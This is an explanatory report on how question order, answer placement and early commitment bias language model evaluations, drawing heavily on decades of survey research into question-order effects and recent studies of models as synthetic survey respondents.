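# How output ordering and early commitment distort language model evaluations

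## What are order effects and early commitment in a language model test?

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers, researchers and governments test these models by asking them questions and scoring the answers. An order effect is a change in an answer caused only by the position of a question, an option or a part of the output. A related problem is early commitment, in which a model settles on an answer before doing the work that should determine it.

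Survey researchers observed similar effects in people long before language models existed, but the way models generate text gives a specific mechanical reason to expect these effects in them.

### How a model writes an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It reads the text so far, called the context, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example "So long and thanks for", where the next token is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with probability 0.33, and other tokens with lower probabilities. The system picks one token, adds it to the context, and computes new probabilities from the longer text. It can always pick the most probable token or, more commonly, draw one at random according to the probabilities. With random draws, the same model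 can give different answers to the same question.

This loop has no step for going back. A model that has written "Yes" can carry on with "actually, that is wrong", so it can contradict itself, but it cannot delete the "Yes". Every later token depends on a text that contains it. (Diffusion language models, a less common design, do not write strictly from left to right. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) shows that such a model can fix its final answer while the reasoning printed above that answer is still unsettled.)

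The context usually holds more than the current question. It may also include standing instructions, worked examples and all the earlier turns of the conversation. Nothing carries over between conversations unless someone supplies it. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the guide to the interface that programs use to reach the company's Claude models, describes the interface as stateless by default, which means the developer's program sends the whole history with every request. A tester who leaves out the history gives the model a fresh context, a new conversation without the earlier questions or outputs. A tester can also write the model's earlier turns by hand, because the interface does not require the model to have written them. An answer that a tester writes into the model's turn is called an inserted answer.

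When someone tests a model by opening a new chat in a consumer product, the model may still have information from earlier use. ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories and files, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Even a "temporary" chat can use existing memories unless the user selects an unpersonalized mode before the first message, as OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* explains.

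### Reasoning before the answer

If each token becomes input for the next, a model can help itself by writing out intermediate steps, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. At first they prompted it with phrases such as "Let's think step by step". Developers have since trained reasoning models, which think in a separate stage before the visible reply. The rationale in Anthropic's *Thinking* is that a model answering in a single pass has to get everything right the first time, without scratch work or checking.

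Testers cannot turn off this thinking stage on several of the newest models. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 reject requests to disable it, and OpenAI documents the same for GPT-6.2 Astra. An answer that appears first in the visible reply may therefore have been written last. In one of Anthropic's examples, the prompt asks Claude Opus 5.5 a multiple-choice question and demands only the letter of the correct option. The visible reply is just the letter C, but the response used 32 output tokens because the model did some thinking before it wrote the letter.

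Hidden thinking can also remain in the context after the turn that produced it, as it does by default in many Claude models and in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. When a transcript shows only one-word answers, the model's context may therefore be much longer than the transcript.

### Benchmarks and judges

The standard test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. The widely used MMLU benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce a sample prompt that contains two solved computer science questions, then an unsolved one followed by the word "Answer:", so the next token should be a letter. The tester can record the letter the model writes or compare the probabilities the model assigns to the candidate letters.

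Many tasks have no answer key. To score essays, summaries or advice, developers often use an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares outputs. A judge writes its verdict token by token like any other language model, so order effects can occur in the judge as well as in the model being tested.

### Four places where order enters

The most familiar order effect comes from the list of options inside a question. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) reports that Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found accuracy gaps of roughly 13% to 75% across benchmarks when they reordered the options. It also cites a more recent test of four models, in which Tamba could detect the bias only where accuracy was between about 60% and 95%. Above that range, scores are too close to the ceiling for the bias to show. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) finds less position bias in larger models, and even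 less when the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning.

Order can also vary within a response, since the answer can come before or after the reasoning. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) contains two templates for arithmetic problems. The reasoning-first template has the model write its reasoning under a heading and then give the number, while the answer-first template has it give the number and then explain. Anyone who asks an LLM judge for a score and a justification must also choose which comes first.

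When a test asks several questions in one context, earlier questions or outputs can influence a later answer, which is called carryover. In an assimilation effect, the earlier item pulls the later answer towards it, and in a contrast effect it pushes the later answer away. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) looks for these effects by asking pairs of questions in both orders and leaving the first answer in the conversation. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) isolates the effect of the earlier answer. He inserted a Yes or a No as the model's reply to one question, kept every other token identical, and found that the inserted word shifted the answer to a different question. In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025), however, reversing two questions about the likely outcome of a game made little difference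 to the predictions of OpenAI's o3, though this check covered only one model and one pair of questions.

Finally, a model's own outputs accumulate over many turns. An agent working on a piece of software rereads its earlier plans, code and reports of success, including the mistaken ones. A judge that grades a long batch in one conversation rereads its earlier verdicts, a situation that *AMEL* (2026) examines. Unlike the earlier questions in a questionnaire, which its writer chooses, this earlier text is produced by the model, so two runs of the same test can diverge.

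This report covers the placement of the answer relative to the reasoning, the order of questions, and the accumulation of outputs. In all three, the model's earlier output can be in its context when it writes the answer that is scored. The report does not cover the order of answer options, which has a large literature of its own.

### One question, three scores

An invented example, with made-up figures, illustrates how much these effects can matter. A tester asks one model "Is 391 a prime number?" 100 times in each of three versions, starting a fresh context every time. The model has no hidden thinking stage. The correct answer is No, since 391 is 17 times 23, but the number looks prime because it is not divisible by 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 or 13.

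In the answer-first version, the model must write Yes or No and then explain. It has not written out any division when it answers. If it gives Yes a probability of 0.60 and No a probability of 0.40, it will answer correctly in about 40 of 100 runs. In the runs that open with Yes, the explanation follows a claim that 391 is prime, and a natural continuation is a list of small numbers that do not divide it. The model may occasionally test 17, find that it divides 391, and contradict its first answer, but a scoring program that reads only the first word will still mark the answer wrong.

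In the reasoning-first version the model tries the divisors one by one, usually reaches 17, and then answers. Say it scores 95.

In the after-another-question version, the evaluator returns to the answer-first format but first asks, "Is 391 an odd number?" The model correctly answers Yes, and that answer stays in the context. Its possible effect can be measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of Yes divided by the probability of No. Armstrong measures his shifts on the same scale. Without the earlier question, the log-odds are ln(0.60/0.40), or about 0.41. If the earlier Yes adds 1, they rise to 1.41, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.80 for Yes. The score would then fall from 40 to about 20, an assimilation effect. A contrast effect of the same size would raise the score to about 64 without any improvement in the model's grasp of prime numbers.

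So one model scores 40, 95 or 20, depending on the arrangement. Each score accurately describes what the model does under one arrangement, but it is misleading to report that score as the model's ability to recognise primes, or to compare it with another model's score from a different arrangement.

### Stated and internal commitment

The word "commitment" can mean two things. A stated commitment is an answer already written into the text that the model reads as it continues, such as the opening Yes in the answer-first version. An internal commitment is an answer that the model's internal state already fixes before the text states it. In the reasoning-first version, the model might have been committed to No from the first line, so that the divisions had no effect on its answer. The transcript would look the same whether or not the divisions affected the answer.

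Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, propose one way to measure when a model internally commits to an answer. They gave a small open model simple tasks, such as judging whether the sum of four numbers is even, and had it write several lines ending in a yes/no verdict. At each token before the verdict, they computed the log-odds that the model would continue with yes rather than no. They defined commitment as the first token from which the log-odds favoured the eventual answer by at least 2 (about 88% confidence) and did not flip again before the verdict. On average, commitment came 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict, which itself appeared after roughly 37 to 54 tokens. The log-odds tracked the model's eventual answer even when it was wrong. On a comparison task where the model was right only 84% of the time, it sometimes committed to the wrong answer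 before giving its verdict.

These are short, artificial exercises, and the measurement depends on which answer words the researchers chose. Studies that use a probe, a small classifier trained to read answers from a model's internal state, have a further problem because the probe may detect the next word rather than a decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, looked at moments when a model was about to name a wrong candidate in the middle of its reasoning. Their probe could identify the upcoming name 96.6% of the time but the final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to chance. In another model, with a different task and probe, the final answer was easier to read than the upcoming name. Zhang and colleagues avoid probes by defining commitment from the model's output probabilities, but when they pushed the internal state towards the other answer,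 the written answer did not reliably change.

A tester can remove a stated commitment by changing the format or starting a fresh context, but neither step guarantees that reasoning written before an answer helped produce that answer.

### Bias and noise

More runs reduce random error, or noise, which varies from run to run, but not systematic bias, which shifts the score in the same direction every time. With 100 runs, a score of 40% has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100), or about 5 percentage points. With 10,000 runs, the standard error falls to half a point, but the question about odd numbers still lowers the score by 20 points.

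Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to quantify noise in evaluations. Some noise comes from which questions happen to be in the benchmark, and some comes from the random draws in the model's answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. Testers can't always remove the random draws, because the newest Claude models don't allow any change to the temperature setting, which controls how random their answers are.

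Consistent answers are not evidence that a model is unbiased. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) collected 33 answers to each question from each model, 21 with the options in one order and 12 with the order reversed. All 33 answers were identical for 82.7% of question-model pairs, and the average bias towards the first option was only 2.1 percentage points. Yet in further checks, one model, GPT-5 mini, showed order effects of up to 23.3 points on yes/no questions. If order affects one model that much more than the others, giving them all the same questions in the same order does not make the comparison fair.

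## What did survey research learn about question order and consistency?

To find out whether question order matters, pollsters split a sample at random, ask both halves the same questions in different orders, and compare the answers. Because the split is random, a difference too large to be chance must come from the order. Survey researchers have run these split-sample experiments since the 1940s, and they know a good deal about when order changes an answer but much less about why.

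### The classic experiments

In 1948, interviewers asked Americans whether the United States should let Communist reporters in to send news to their home countries, and 37% said yes. Among respondents who had first answered whether a Communist country like Russia should admit American reporters, 73% said yes. Hyman and Sheatsley published the result in 1950. Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018) recount it in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, where they repeat two other experiments.

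One of these is a 1947 Gallup poll that asked whether labor unions should be free to spend money to help elect or defeat political candidates, and whether businesses should be. In the other, from 1979, Schuman and Presser asked whether a pregnant woman should be able to get a legal abortion if she is married and wants no more children, and whether she should be able to get one if there is a strong chance of a serious defect in the baby. The table also includes a September 1997 Gallup poll that asked 1,002 people whether US President Bill Clinton and Vice President Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) uses this poll as its main example.

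| Question | Yes, in first place | Yes, in second place |
|---|---|---|
| Admit Communist reporters (1948) | 37% | 73% |
| Business contributions (1947) | 13% | 24% |
| Union contributions (1947) | 23% | 16% |
| Abortion, no more children (1979) | 61% | 48% |
| Abortion, birth defect (1979) | 84% | 83% |
| Clinton is honest (1997) | 50% | 57% |
| Gore is honest (1997) | 68% | 60% |

When asked about second, businesses got almost exactly the support that unions got when asked about first, and unions fell most of the way to where businesses had started. This is an assimilation effect, as is the narrowing of the gap between Clinton and Gore from 18 points to 3. The abortion result is a contrast effect. Asking first about birth defects, a widely accepted reason for abortion, lowered support for the other reason by almost 13 points, while question order barely changed the answers about birth defects.

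Pew Research Center has found both kinds of effect in its own polls. In October 2003, 37% of respondents favored legal agreements that would give gay and lesbian couples the rights of married couples, but 45% did so right after a question about gay marriage. As with abortion, this contrast effect was one-sided. In November 2008, after Barack Obama's election, 66% said that Republican leaders should work with Obama, but 81% said so right after a question about whether Democratic leaders should work with Republicans. Support for Democratic cooperation was 82% when that question came first and 71% when it came second. In both orders, answers to the second question moved toward answers to the first.

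Question order can also change reports of fact. *Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) describes a test in the US National Crime Survey. A random half of the adults in a city sample answered a long series of attitude questions about crime before they reported crimes against themselves. That half reported about 20% more personal crimes and 13% more property crimes than the other half. Much of the increase was in minor incidents, and analysts who studied it concluded that the extra questions had led to better reporting. An order effect therefore shows that two versions of a questionnaire give different results, but not which version is more accurate.

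### Repeating the experiments in 12 countries

Nearly all the early experiments used American respondents. Between 2013 and 2015, Stark and colleagues repeated the contributions and abortion experiments on 14 random samples of the general population in 12 countries, with 25,640 people in all.

The researchers predicted that if the order effect in the contributions experiment arises because people feel they must treat two rivals alike, it would appear only where the public already favored one of them. The public did have a preference in 7 of the 11 samples that received these questions. Americans, Canadians, Britons and the Dutch were more willing to let unions spend money on elections, while the Danes, Taiwanese and Icelanders were more willing to let businesses do so. In all of these countries except Iceland, support for the less popular side rose by roughly 4 to 6 points when its question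 came second. In the four samples without a clear preference (two from Germany, one each from Norway and Sweden), order made no detectable difference. This is good evidence for the explanation, because a general habit of answering would not so easily account for the lack of an effect where the theory predicts none.

The results do not fit the theory perfectly. The United States and Canada were the only countries where the more popular side also lost support, as it had in 1947. Iceland showed a contrast effect, the reverse of what the theory predicts. Support for business contributions there was already higher than support for union contributions, and it rose from 8.6% to 12.9% when the union question came first.

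The abortion effect appeared in every country except Japan, with drops ranging from 3 points in Sweden to about 21 in both German samples. The Japanese survey differed from the others in two ways that might matter. It relied entirely on face-to-face interviews, and its translation asked whether an abortion would be "OK" instead of whether it should be legal.

Order mattered much less for comparisons between countries. When Stark and colleagues correlated each country's result in one order with its result in the other, the correlations were between 0.91 and 0.99, so a country with relatively high support in one order nearly always had relatively high support in the other. Two countries could still change places. With the no-more-children question first, support was 80% in one of the German samples and 73% in the Netherlands. With that question second, it was 60% in the German sample and 61%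 in the Netherlands. Even if a researcher had given both countries the same questionnaire, the question order would have determined which country showed more support.

The famous cases also make order effects look more common than they are. Kalton and Schuman note that many experiments found no order effect, even with closely related questions. Smith reports two counts in *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects*. Schuman and Presser checked 113 attitude questions whose surrounding questions happened to differ between versions of a 1971 survey. Eight showed a significant difference, two more than chance would produce, and they judged three of the eight to be real. Smith did the same for 358 questions in the 1988 General Social Survey, a long-running American study, and judged six to be real. By these counts, about one question in 40 to 60 shows an unexpected order effect. Smith thinks the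 true rate is higher, because both surveys kept questions on the same topic together in a fixed block, and those are the questions most likely to affect each other.

Several experiments found question-order effects even when many unrelated questions came in between, but when Tourangeau and colleagues combined such experiments, they found that intervening questions weakened the effects. Sometimes earlier questions affect only one later item. In one of Smith's examples, questions about feeling alienated from society lowered people's confidence in the first of 13 institutions on a list but not in the other 12.

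A study that finds no order effect may have been too small to detect one. In 2014 Klein and colleagues ran a version of the reporters experiment on 36 separate samples. The effect was clear in the pooled data, but it was significant and in the expected direction in only 36% of the samples. Stark and colleagues point out that 28 of the samples had fewer than 150 people, while the original study had about 1,200.

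### Why would an earlier question change an answer?

Schuman and Ludwig proposed in 1983 that when people are asked about two rivals, the second question reminds them of a norm of evenhandedness. Someone who distrusts businesses may refuse them a right without thinking much about it. If the same person has just granted that right to unions, the refusal looks unfair. According to Stark and colleagues, this account requires that respondents accept the norm, prefer one party to the other, and not have already thought of the norm during the first question.

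The 12-country results support the idea that the order effect requires respondents to have a preference. They give less support to the idea that respondents must not have thought of the fairness norm before the second question. If that were required, better-educated people, who might think of fairness sooner, should show smaller effects. Of 44 tests for a difference by education, two were significant, about as many as chance alone would produce. The effect on business contributions was stronger in more individualistic countries, perhaps because people in collectivist countries have fairness in mind from the start, but that comparison covers only eight countries.

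In a later run of the reporters experiment, which Smith reanalyzed, 40% of the people who would keep Communist reporters out still thought American reporters should have access to Communist countries when that question came first. Only 22% did when they had already refused the Communists. People who would admit Communist reporters almost all wanted access for Americans too, in either order. This is what evenhandedness predicts, since only people who have refused one side must refuse the other to be consistent. The comparison is a little rough, because order also affects how many people refuse the Communists, and so who belongs to each group.

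Evenhandedness cannot explain the abortion effect, in which the answers move apart. The usual explanation has been subtraction. In conversation, people do not normally ask for the same information twice, so a respondent who has just answered a question about birth defects may assume that the next question, about a woman who wants no more children, concerns women with other reasons. Without the most persuasive reason, support drops. Kalton and Schuman suggest the same reading for a British experiment on driving. When the general question about driving standards came first, 34% of respondents said that standards had fallen. When it followed a question about younger drivers, 27% said so, perhaps because they took the general question to be about all other drivers.

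Evidence has accumulated against the subtraction explanation for abortion. Bishop, Oldendick and Tuchfarber asked people why they favored or opposed abortion for a woman who wants no more children, and none of them mentioned birth defects, so there may have been nothing to subtract. Smith noticed another problem in the 1979 data. People who reject abortion even for birth defects have no favorable reason to subtract, so order should not affect them. Yet their support for abortion for a woman who wants no more children was about 13 points lower when the birth-defect question came first, the same drop as among everyone else. The group was tiny, though, with 3 supporters out of 47 people when the birth-defect question came first and 10 out of 52 when it came second.

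The Scandinavian results are harder to explain by subtraction, which requires birth defects to be the more convincing reason for abortion. In Denmark and Norway they were not, since about 91% of Danes and 86% of Norwegians said yes to whichever question came first. Asking about birth defects first still lowered support for the other kind of abortion by about 10 points in both countries. The drop was smaller in Sweden, where the two reasons were also about equally popular.

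Perceptual contrast is the main rival explanation. A medium weight feels light to someone who has just put down a heavy one, and the wish for no more children may likewise look like a weaker reason for abortion right after a question about a serious birth defect. Contrast can explain Smith's finding, because even an opponent of both kinds of abortion can see one as the better reason. The Scandinavian results are a problem for this explanation too, since it also requires a difference between the reasons. Stark and colleagues suggest that the difference may exist but that a yes/no question is too coarse to show it, just as a person can call two stones heavy and still know which is heavier. A rating scale would test this. Their data also contain another problem for the contrast explanation, because countries with a wider gap between the two reasons did not have larger order effects (the correlation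 was 0.07).

Smith also suggests that the birth-defect question may change how respondents interpret the no-more-children question. Respondents who are asked the no-more-children question first may imagine hardships behind the woman's wish. After a question about a specific hardship, they notice that the general question mentions none and treat it as being only about unwanted children. This would affect supporters and opponents alike. It might even fit the Scandinavian results, if the high support there when the general question came first depended partly on hardships that respondents had read into it. But this is a conjecture, and after four decades the abortion effect, though one of the best replicated in survey research, still has no settled explanation.

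The inclusion/exclusion model, which Schwarz and Bless put forward in 1992, tries to explain both assimilation and contrast. As Schwarz and Bohner (2001) describe it in *The Construction of Attitudes*, a person judges something by forming a picture of it and a standard to compare it with. An earlier question brings information to mind. If the person includes that information in the picture, the judgment moves towards it (assimilation). If they use it to build the standard instead, the judgment moves away from it (contrast).

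Stapel and Schwarz showed that a question about Colin Powell could raise or lower people's ratings of the Republican Party, depending on its wording. Powell, a widely respected American general, had joined the party but declined to run as its presidential candidate. People first asked which party he had joined rated the Republicans more highly than people asked nothing about him. People first asked which party had offered him the candidacy rated the Republicans lower. The first wording leads respondents to count Powell as a Republican, while the second draws attention to his refusal and makes him a standard that other Republicans fail to meet. Because the experimenters chose each wording to produce its result, this is strong evidence that thinking about the same person can push a judgment either way.

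The model is less helpful for predicting the effect of a new pair of questions. Under the model, two individual politicians are separate objects, so each should serve as a standard for judging the other, and comparison with the less trusted Clinton should have made Gore look better. Gore's rating fell instead. Moore, who reviewed the 1997 poll in 2002, thought that people saw the two men as much alike. The result fits the model if we assume that respondents included each man in their impression of the other. But to predict it, a researcher would have to know beforehand that people saw Clinton and Gore this way, which can't be learned from the wording of the questions.

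### Moore's four types

Moore classified order effects by how the percentages for two questions change when each is asked second instead of first, rather than by cause. The figures below come from Wang and Busemeyer, who excluded people who gave no yes-or-no answer, so the Clinton and Gore numbers are slightly higher than in the published poll results.

| Type | Pair of questions | First item | Second item |
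|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Clinton / Gore honest | 53% → 59% | 76% → 67% |
| Contrast | Gingrich / Dole honest | 48% → 41% | 69% → 71% |
| Additive | Whites dislike blacks / blacks dislike whites | 42% → 54% | 46% → 56% |
| Subtractive | Pete Rose / Joe Jackson in Hall of Fame | 66% → 54% | 48% → 36% |

In a consistency effect the two percentages move closer together, and in a contrast effect they move apart. In an additive effect each percentage is higher when its question is asked second, and in a subtractive effect each is lower. A subtractive effect is only a pattern in the numbers and isn't necessarily connected to the subtraction explanation of the abortion results. Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole were both leading Republicans when Gallup asked about them in 1995, so nearly identical questions produced opposite results for two pairs of political allies.

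Measuring an order effect by the gap between two items can miss additive and subtractive effects, because both items can shift by similar amounts in the same direction. The gap between Rose and Jackson, two baseball players with gambling scandals in their past, was about 18 points in both question positions, although each man's figure fell by more than 12 points when he was asked about second.

### The QQ equality

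Wang and Busemeyer found a regularity that could hold across all four of these types. They derived it from the mathematics of quantum theory, which physicists use for measurements whose results depend on the order of measurement. They borrowed only the rules for calculating probabilities and did not propose that the brain is a quantum device.

In their model, a person's belief is an arrow of length 1. Each question has two axes at right angles, one for yes and one for no, and the probability of an answer is the square of the arrow's coordinate on that answer's axis. Giving an answer turns the arrow onto that answer's axis. The arrow's new position determines the probabilities for the next question, so the order of the questions can affect the answers.

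They illustrate this with a simplified version of the Clinton and Gore poll. The arrow's coordinate on the Clinton-yes axis is 0.8367, which gives a 0.70 probability of a yes for Clinton when the question about him comes first. The corresponding probability for Gore is 0.96. Because the Clinton axes are at 45 degrees to the Gore axes, once a person has answered about one man, the probability of a yes for the other is 0.50, whatever the first answer was. The gap between the two men therefore disappears when each is asked about second.

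The model has a consequence that does not depend on the angle, on the starting belief or on the number of dimensions. Put a pair of yes/no questions, A and B, to one group in the order AB and to another group in the order BA. The QQ equality is then:

p(A yes, then B no) + p(A no, then B yes) = p(B yes, then A no) + p(B no, then A yes)

Each side is the share of people who give one yes and one no. In the simplified example, 0.35 + 0.15 equals 0.48 + 0.02. The real poll came very close to this pattern:

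- With Clinton first, 0.0447 of respondents said yes to Clinton and no to Gore, and 0.1767 said no to Clinton and yes to Gore. The total is 0.2214.
- With Gore first, 0.1991 said yes to Gore and no to Clinton, and 0.0255 said no to Gore and yes to Clinton. The total is 0.2246.

The totals differ by 0.003, far less than the standard error of about 0.028. Order did change the split between yes and no among people who gave the same answer twice. When Gore came first, the share of respondents who said yes twice rose from 49% to 56%, and the share who said no twice fell from 29% to 21%. So although Moore calls this pattern a consistency effect, respondents were no more likely to give matching answers in one order than in the other.

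The equality also held, within sampling error, for the Gingrich and Dole poll, the poll on racial hostility, and two laboratory experiments. It failed badly for Rose and Jackson, where 34% gave mixed answers in one order and 19% in the other. Wang and Busemeyer argue that it should fail there because the derivation assumes that nothing but the first answer changes the setting for the second question. In that poll, interviewers also read out some background about each player just before asking about him. Wang and colleagues later tested the equality on a large set of surveys, and Ohio State's *Context effects produced by question orders reveal quantum nature of human judgments* (2014) describes the accuracy of the predictions as unusual for the social sciences.

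The equality holds trivially where order has no effect, but it can also hold where order matters, so passing the test does not show that a questionnaire is free of order effects. Small samples pass easily. In one of the laboratory experiments, the two sides differed by 7.6 points, which was not significant with 224 people. Data can also pass without quantum probabilities. Suppose that a third of respondents repeat their first answer to the second question, while everyone else reports a fixed opinion. The repeaters never give mixed answers, and the others give them equally often in both orders, so the equality holds exactly, even though the two percentages move towards each other. Wang and Busemeyer show that ordinary probability models do not satisfy the equality in general, but particular models, such as this one, can satisfy it.

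The quantum model also has trouble explaining why people who answer a question, then a different one, and then the first one again usually repeat their original answer. Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues (2014) showed in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* that the standard form of the theory cannot produce both this repetition and an order effect for the same pair of questions. In the arrow picture, answering the second question turns the arrow away from the first answer, so the first answer is no longer certain.

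Busemeyer, who co-wrote that criticism, later tested it. Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, put 12 sets of questions to 325 people in this A-B-A pattern and reported that the intervening question made the repeated answer less certain, as the quantum model requires. The experiment did not end the disagreement. *Quantum-like cognition and decision-making in the light of quantum measurement theory* (2025) still treats repetition as the typical behavior that a model has to reproduce. *Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition* (2026) stresses that the equality has held in studies of attitudes, perception and memory, even though it has no parameter that could be adjusted to fit the data. This counts in the equality's favor, and it is why researchers have since tried the same test on language models. But it is stronger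 evidence for a pattern in the answers than for any one explanation of that pattern.

### Hearing a question and answering it

In the usual split-sample experiment, people in the second condition have both heard and answered another question first, and either could cause the effect. Hearing about birth defects may be enough to change how a person thinks about abortion, or the change may happen only if the person also answers yes or no.

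Smith sorted respondents by their first answer. In 8 of the 10 experiments where he could do this, the order effect appeared only, or more strongly, among people who had given certain answers. For example, asking about alienation first lowered confidence in major companies from 23% to 12% among people who agreed that the rich get richer and the poor get poorer, but left it at 39% among those who disagreed. In a finer breakdown, the least alienated people became 11.5 points more confident in companies after the alienation questions, while those in the middle of the scale became 23 points less confident. The average effect across a sample can therefore be much smaller than the effect on the individuals in it.

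This still does not prove that the act of answering matters. People who agreed with the statement about the rich and the poor already held that view, and hearing the topic might have been enough to bring it to mind. Smith suspected that expressing a view has more influence than just thinking of it, but had no data to separate the two.

Experiments by White, Pothos and Jarrett, in *The cost of asking* (2020) and their earlier work, separate the effect of rating an item from the effect of seeing it. In the earlier studies, from 2014 and 2015, participants saw pairs of items, one appealing and one unappealing, such as smartphone advertisements or celebrities' faces. The order within a pair stayed the same, and participants always rated the second item. The only difference was whether they rated the first item or just looked at it. Rating the first item made the rating of the second more extreme.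 Participants rated an unappealing advertisement lower if they had rated the appealing one before it, and an appealing advertisement higher if they had rated the unappealing one before it. White and colleagues call this the evaluation bias.

In 2020, researchers tested for the effect in a more realistic setting, an opinion survey about people's own organizations, where nobody could choose items with exactly opposite appeal. The effect appeared in all four experiments, which were run in two languages with 868 people and 84 organizations.

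The result is surprising because people form an impression of a face or an advertisement almost automatically, even when no one asks for a rating. Some familiar explanations don't fit it well. If rating an appealing item made its good features easier to recall, people should notice more good features in the next item and rate it higher. A wish to be consistent does not obviously explain the result either, since participants had no reason to think that the items belonged together. White and colleagues find that two formal models can broadly reproduce the bias: a version of the quantum model and an older belief-adjustment model by Hogarth and Einhorn, in which each judgment shifts the starting point for the next. The inclusion/exclusion model can also explain it, though less naturally, if rating an item makes people more aware of its influence and so more inclined to treat it as a standard.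 A simpler possibility is that people look more closely at something they have to rate.

White and colleagues also review studies in which people's later judgments on related matters moved toward an earlier decision instead of away from it. Holyoak and Simon found that people came to rate the arguments in a complex legal case in ways that suited the verdict they had reached. Sharot and colleagues had people choose blindly between two options, and their later preferences shifted in response to the choice, but not when a computer chose for them. The direction may depend on how the items relate to each other. A verdict gives people something to be consistent with when they rate the arguments, whereas one smartphone advertisement has no bearing on another.

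Order effects have divided researchers over what a survey measures. Schwarz and Bohner describe one camp that sees these effects as errors in measuring opinions people really hold, and another that thinks people mostly construct their opinions on the spot from whatever comes to mind. In *Self-Generated Validity and Other Effects of Measurement*, Feldman and Lynch (1988) argue that if the second camp is even partly right, a question can create an opinion, attitude or intention that was not in the person's memory before. People will then base their next answer on the one they just gave if they can easily recall it and it seems more informative than anything else that comes to mind.

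Question order can mislead researchers by making answers consistent, which normally counts as a sign that a questionnaire works. Suppose a survey asks people how healthy a food is and then how much they like it. If the two answers agree, the researcher may conclude that beliefs about health drive liking. But respondents who had never considered the matter might have worked out the second answer from the first, in which case the survey itself created the relationship. Feldman and Lynch call this self-generated validity.

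Being asked a question can also affect what people do afterwards. Companies often ask customers whether they intend to buy something and then check how well the answers predict sales. Chandon, Morwitz and Reinartz (2005), in *Do Intentions Really Predict Behavior?*, tested whether the asking itself improves the prediction. Because customers outside the survey had never stated their intentions, the researchers used data from the surveyed customers to build a statistical model that estimated what both groups had intended before the survey. Across three large field studies, the correlation between these estimated intentions and later purchases was on average 58% higher among surveyed customers than among similar customers who had not been surveyed. For example, if the correlation were 0.30 without a survey, it would be about 0.47 with one. A company that judged its forecasts by the customers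 it had surveyed would overestimate how accurate those forecasts are for everyone else.

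## Do a language model's answers depend on the questions it has already answered?

Researchers now give questionnaires to language models as well as to people. Some want to learn which opinions a model tends to express. Others hope that a model playing an invented person can replace a human respondent, since interviews are getting more expensive and fewer people agree to them. Both groups face the problem of question order, which is in some ways easier to study in a model than in a person. A tester can ask the same model the same questions in both orders, with a fresh context each time, and can even choose the model's earlier answer.

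### Models as survey respondents

Early studies mostly varied the order of the options within a question. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put questions from a large US Census Bureau survey to 43 models. The models favored options in certain positions or with certain labels, such as the letter A. When the researchers shuffled the options, the answers spread almost evenly over them, whatever the size of the model. Much of what had looked like an opinion was a preference for a label or position. Because their answers were spread this way, the models appeared to best represent the groups whose own answers were the most evenly spread.

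Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested whether models share the biases of human respondents, who tend to pick options near the top of a written list. They took 271 opinion questions from a Pew panel, reversed the options, and collected 50 answers to each version from each of nine models, all from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation. The reversal significantly shifted the answers of seven models. The three base models, trained only to continue text, shifted one way, and four models further trained to follow instructions shifted the other way. All nine also changed their answers significantly in some tests that added typos or scrambled letters, which people can easily read past. A shift after reordering is therefore weak evidence that these models share a human bias.

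Rupprecht and colleagues have since run a much larger test, which *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* summarizes. They asked 18 models questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of social and political values, in 334,800 simulated interviews, changing the prompt in ten ways. Almost all the models had a recency bias, choosing an option more often when it came last.

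All three studies concern bias from the options within one question. A tester can remove that bias by shuffling the options, but the results may still be distorted if the model's answer depends on earlier questions.

### The same questionnaire in random order

Kim and Cho (2026), in *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, tested the effect of question order on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. They had the model answer as thousands of invented Koreans, each with an age, sex, occupation, home province and short life story, and compared its answers with those from South Korea's national media survey. The order experiment used 1,141 of these personas. The model answered 36 questions as each persona, three times in one fixed order and once in a random order drawn separately for that persona. The three fixed-order runs show how much the answers vary by chance.

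Random order significantly changed five of the eight yes/no results. The table gives the percentage who said they used each service.

| Service | Human survey | Model, fixed order | Model, random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-form video | 69.8 | 33.4 | 60.1 |
| Paid subscriptions | 22.9 | 40.1 | 49.8 |
| Generative AI | 13.8 | 41.1 | 46.9 |
| Social networks | 61.4 | 49.5 | 53.2 |
| Metaverse | 5.5 | 1.6 | 3.3 |

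Results differed by at most 2.8 points between any two fixed-order runs, so all the shifts except the metaverse one are clearly larger than chance variation. On short-form video, 32% of the personas gave a different answer when the order was random, compared with 14% between two runs in the same order.

Shuffling reduced the average error over the eight questions from 16.8 to 14.8 points, but only because the error on the short-form video question fell. On the other seven questions, the average error rose by about 1.5 points, as the model's estimates for generative AI and subscriptions moved even further above the human figures.

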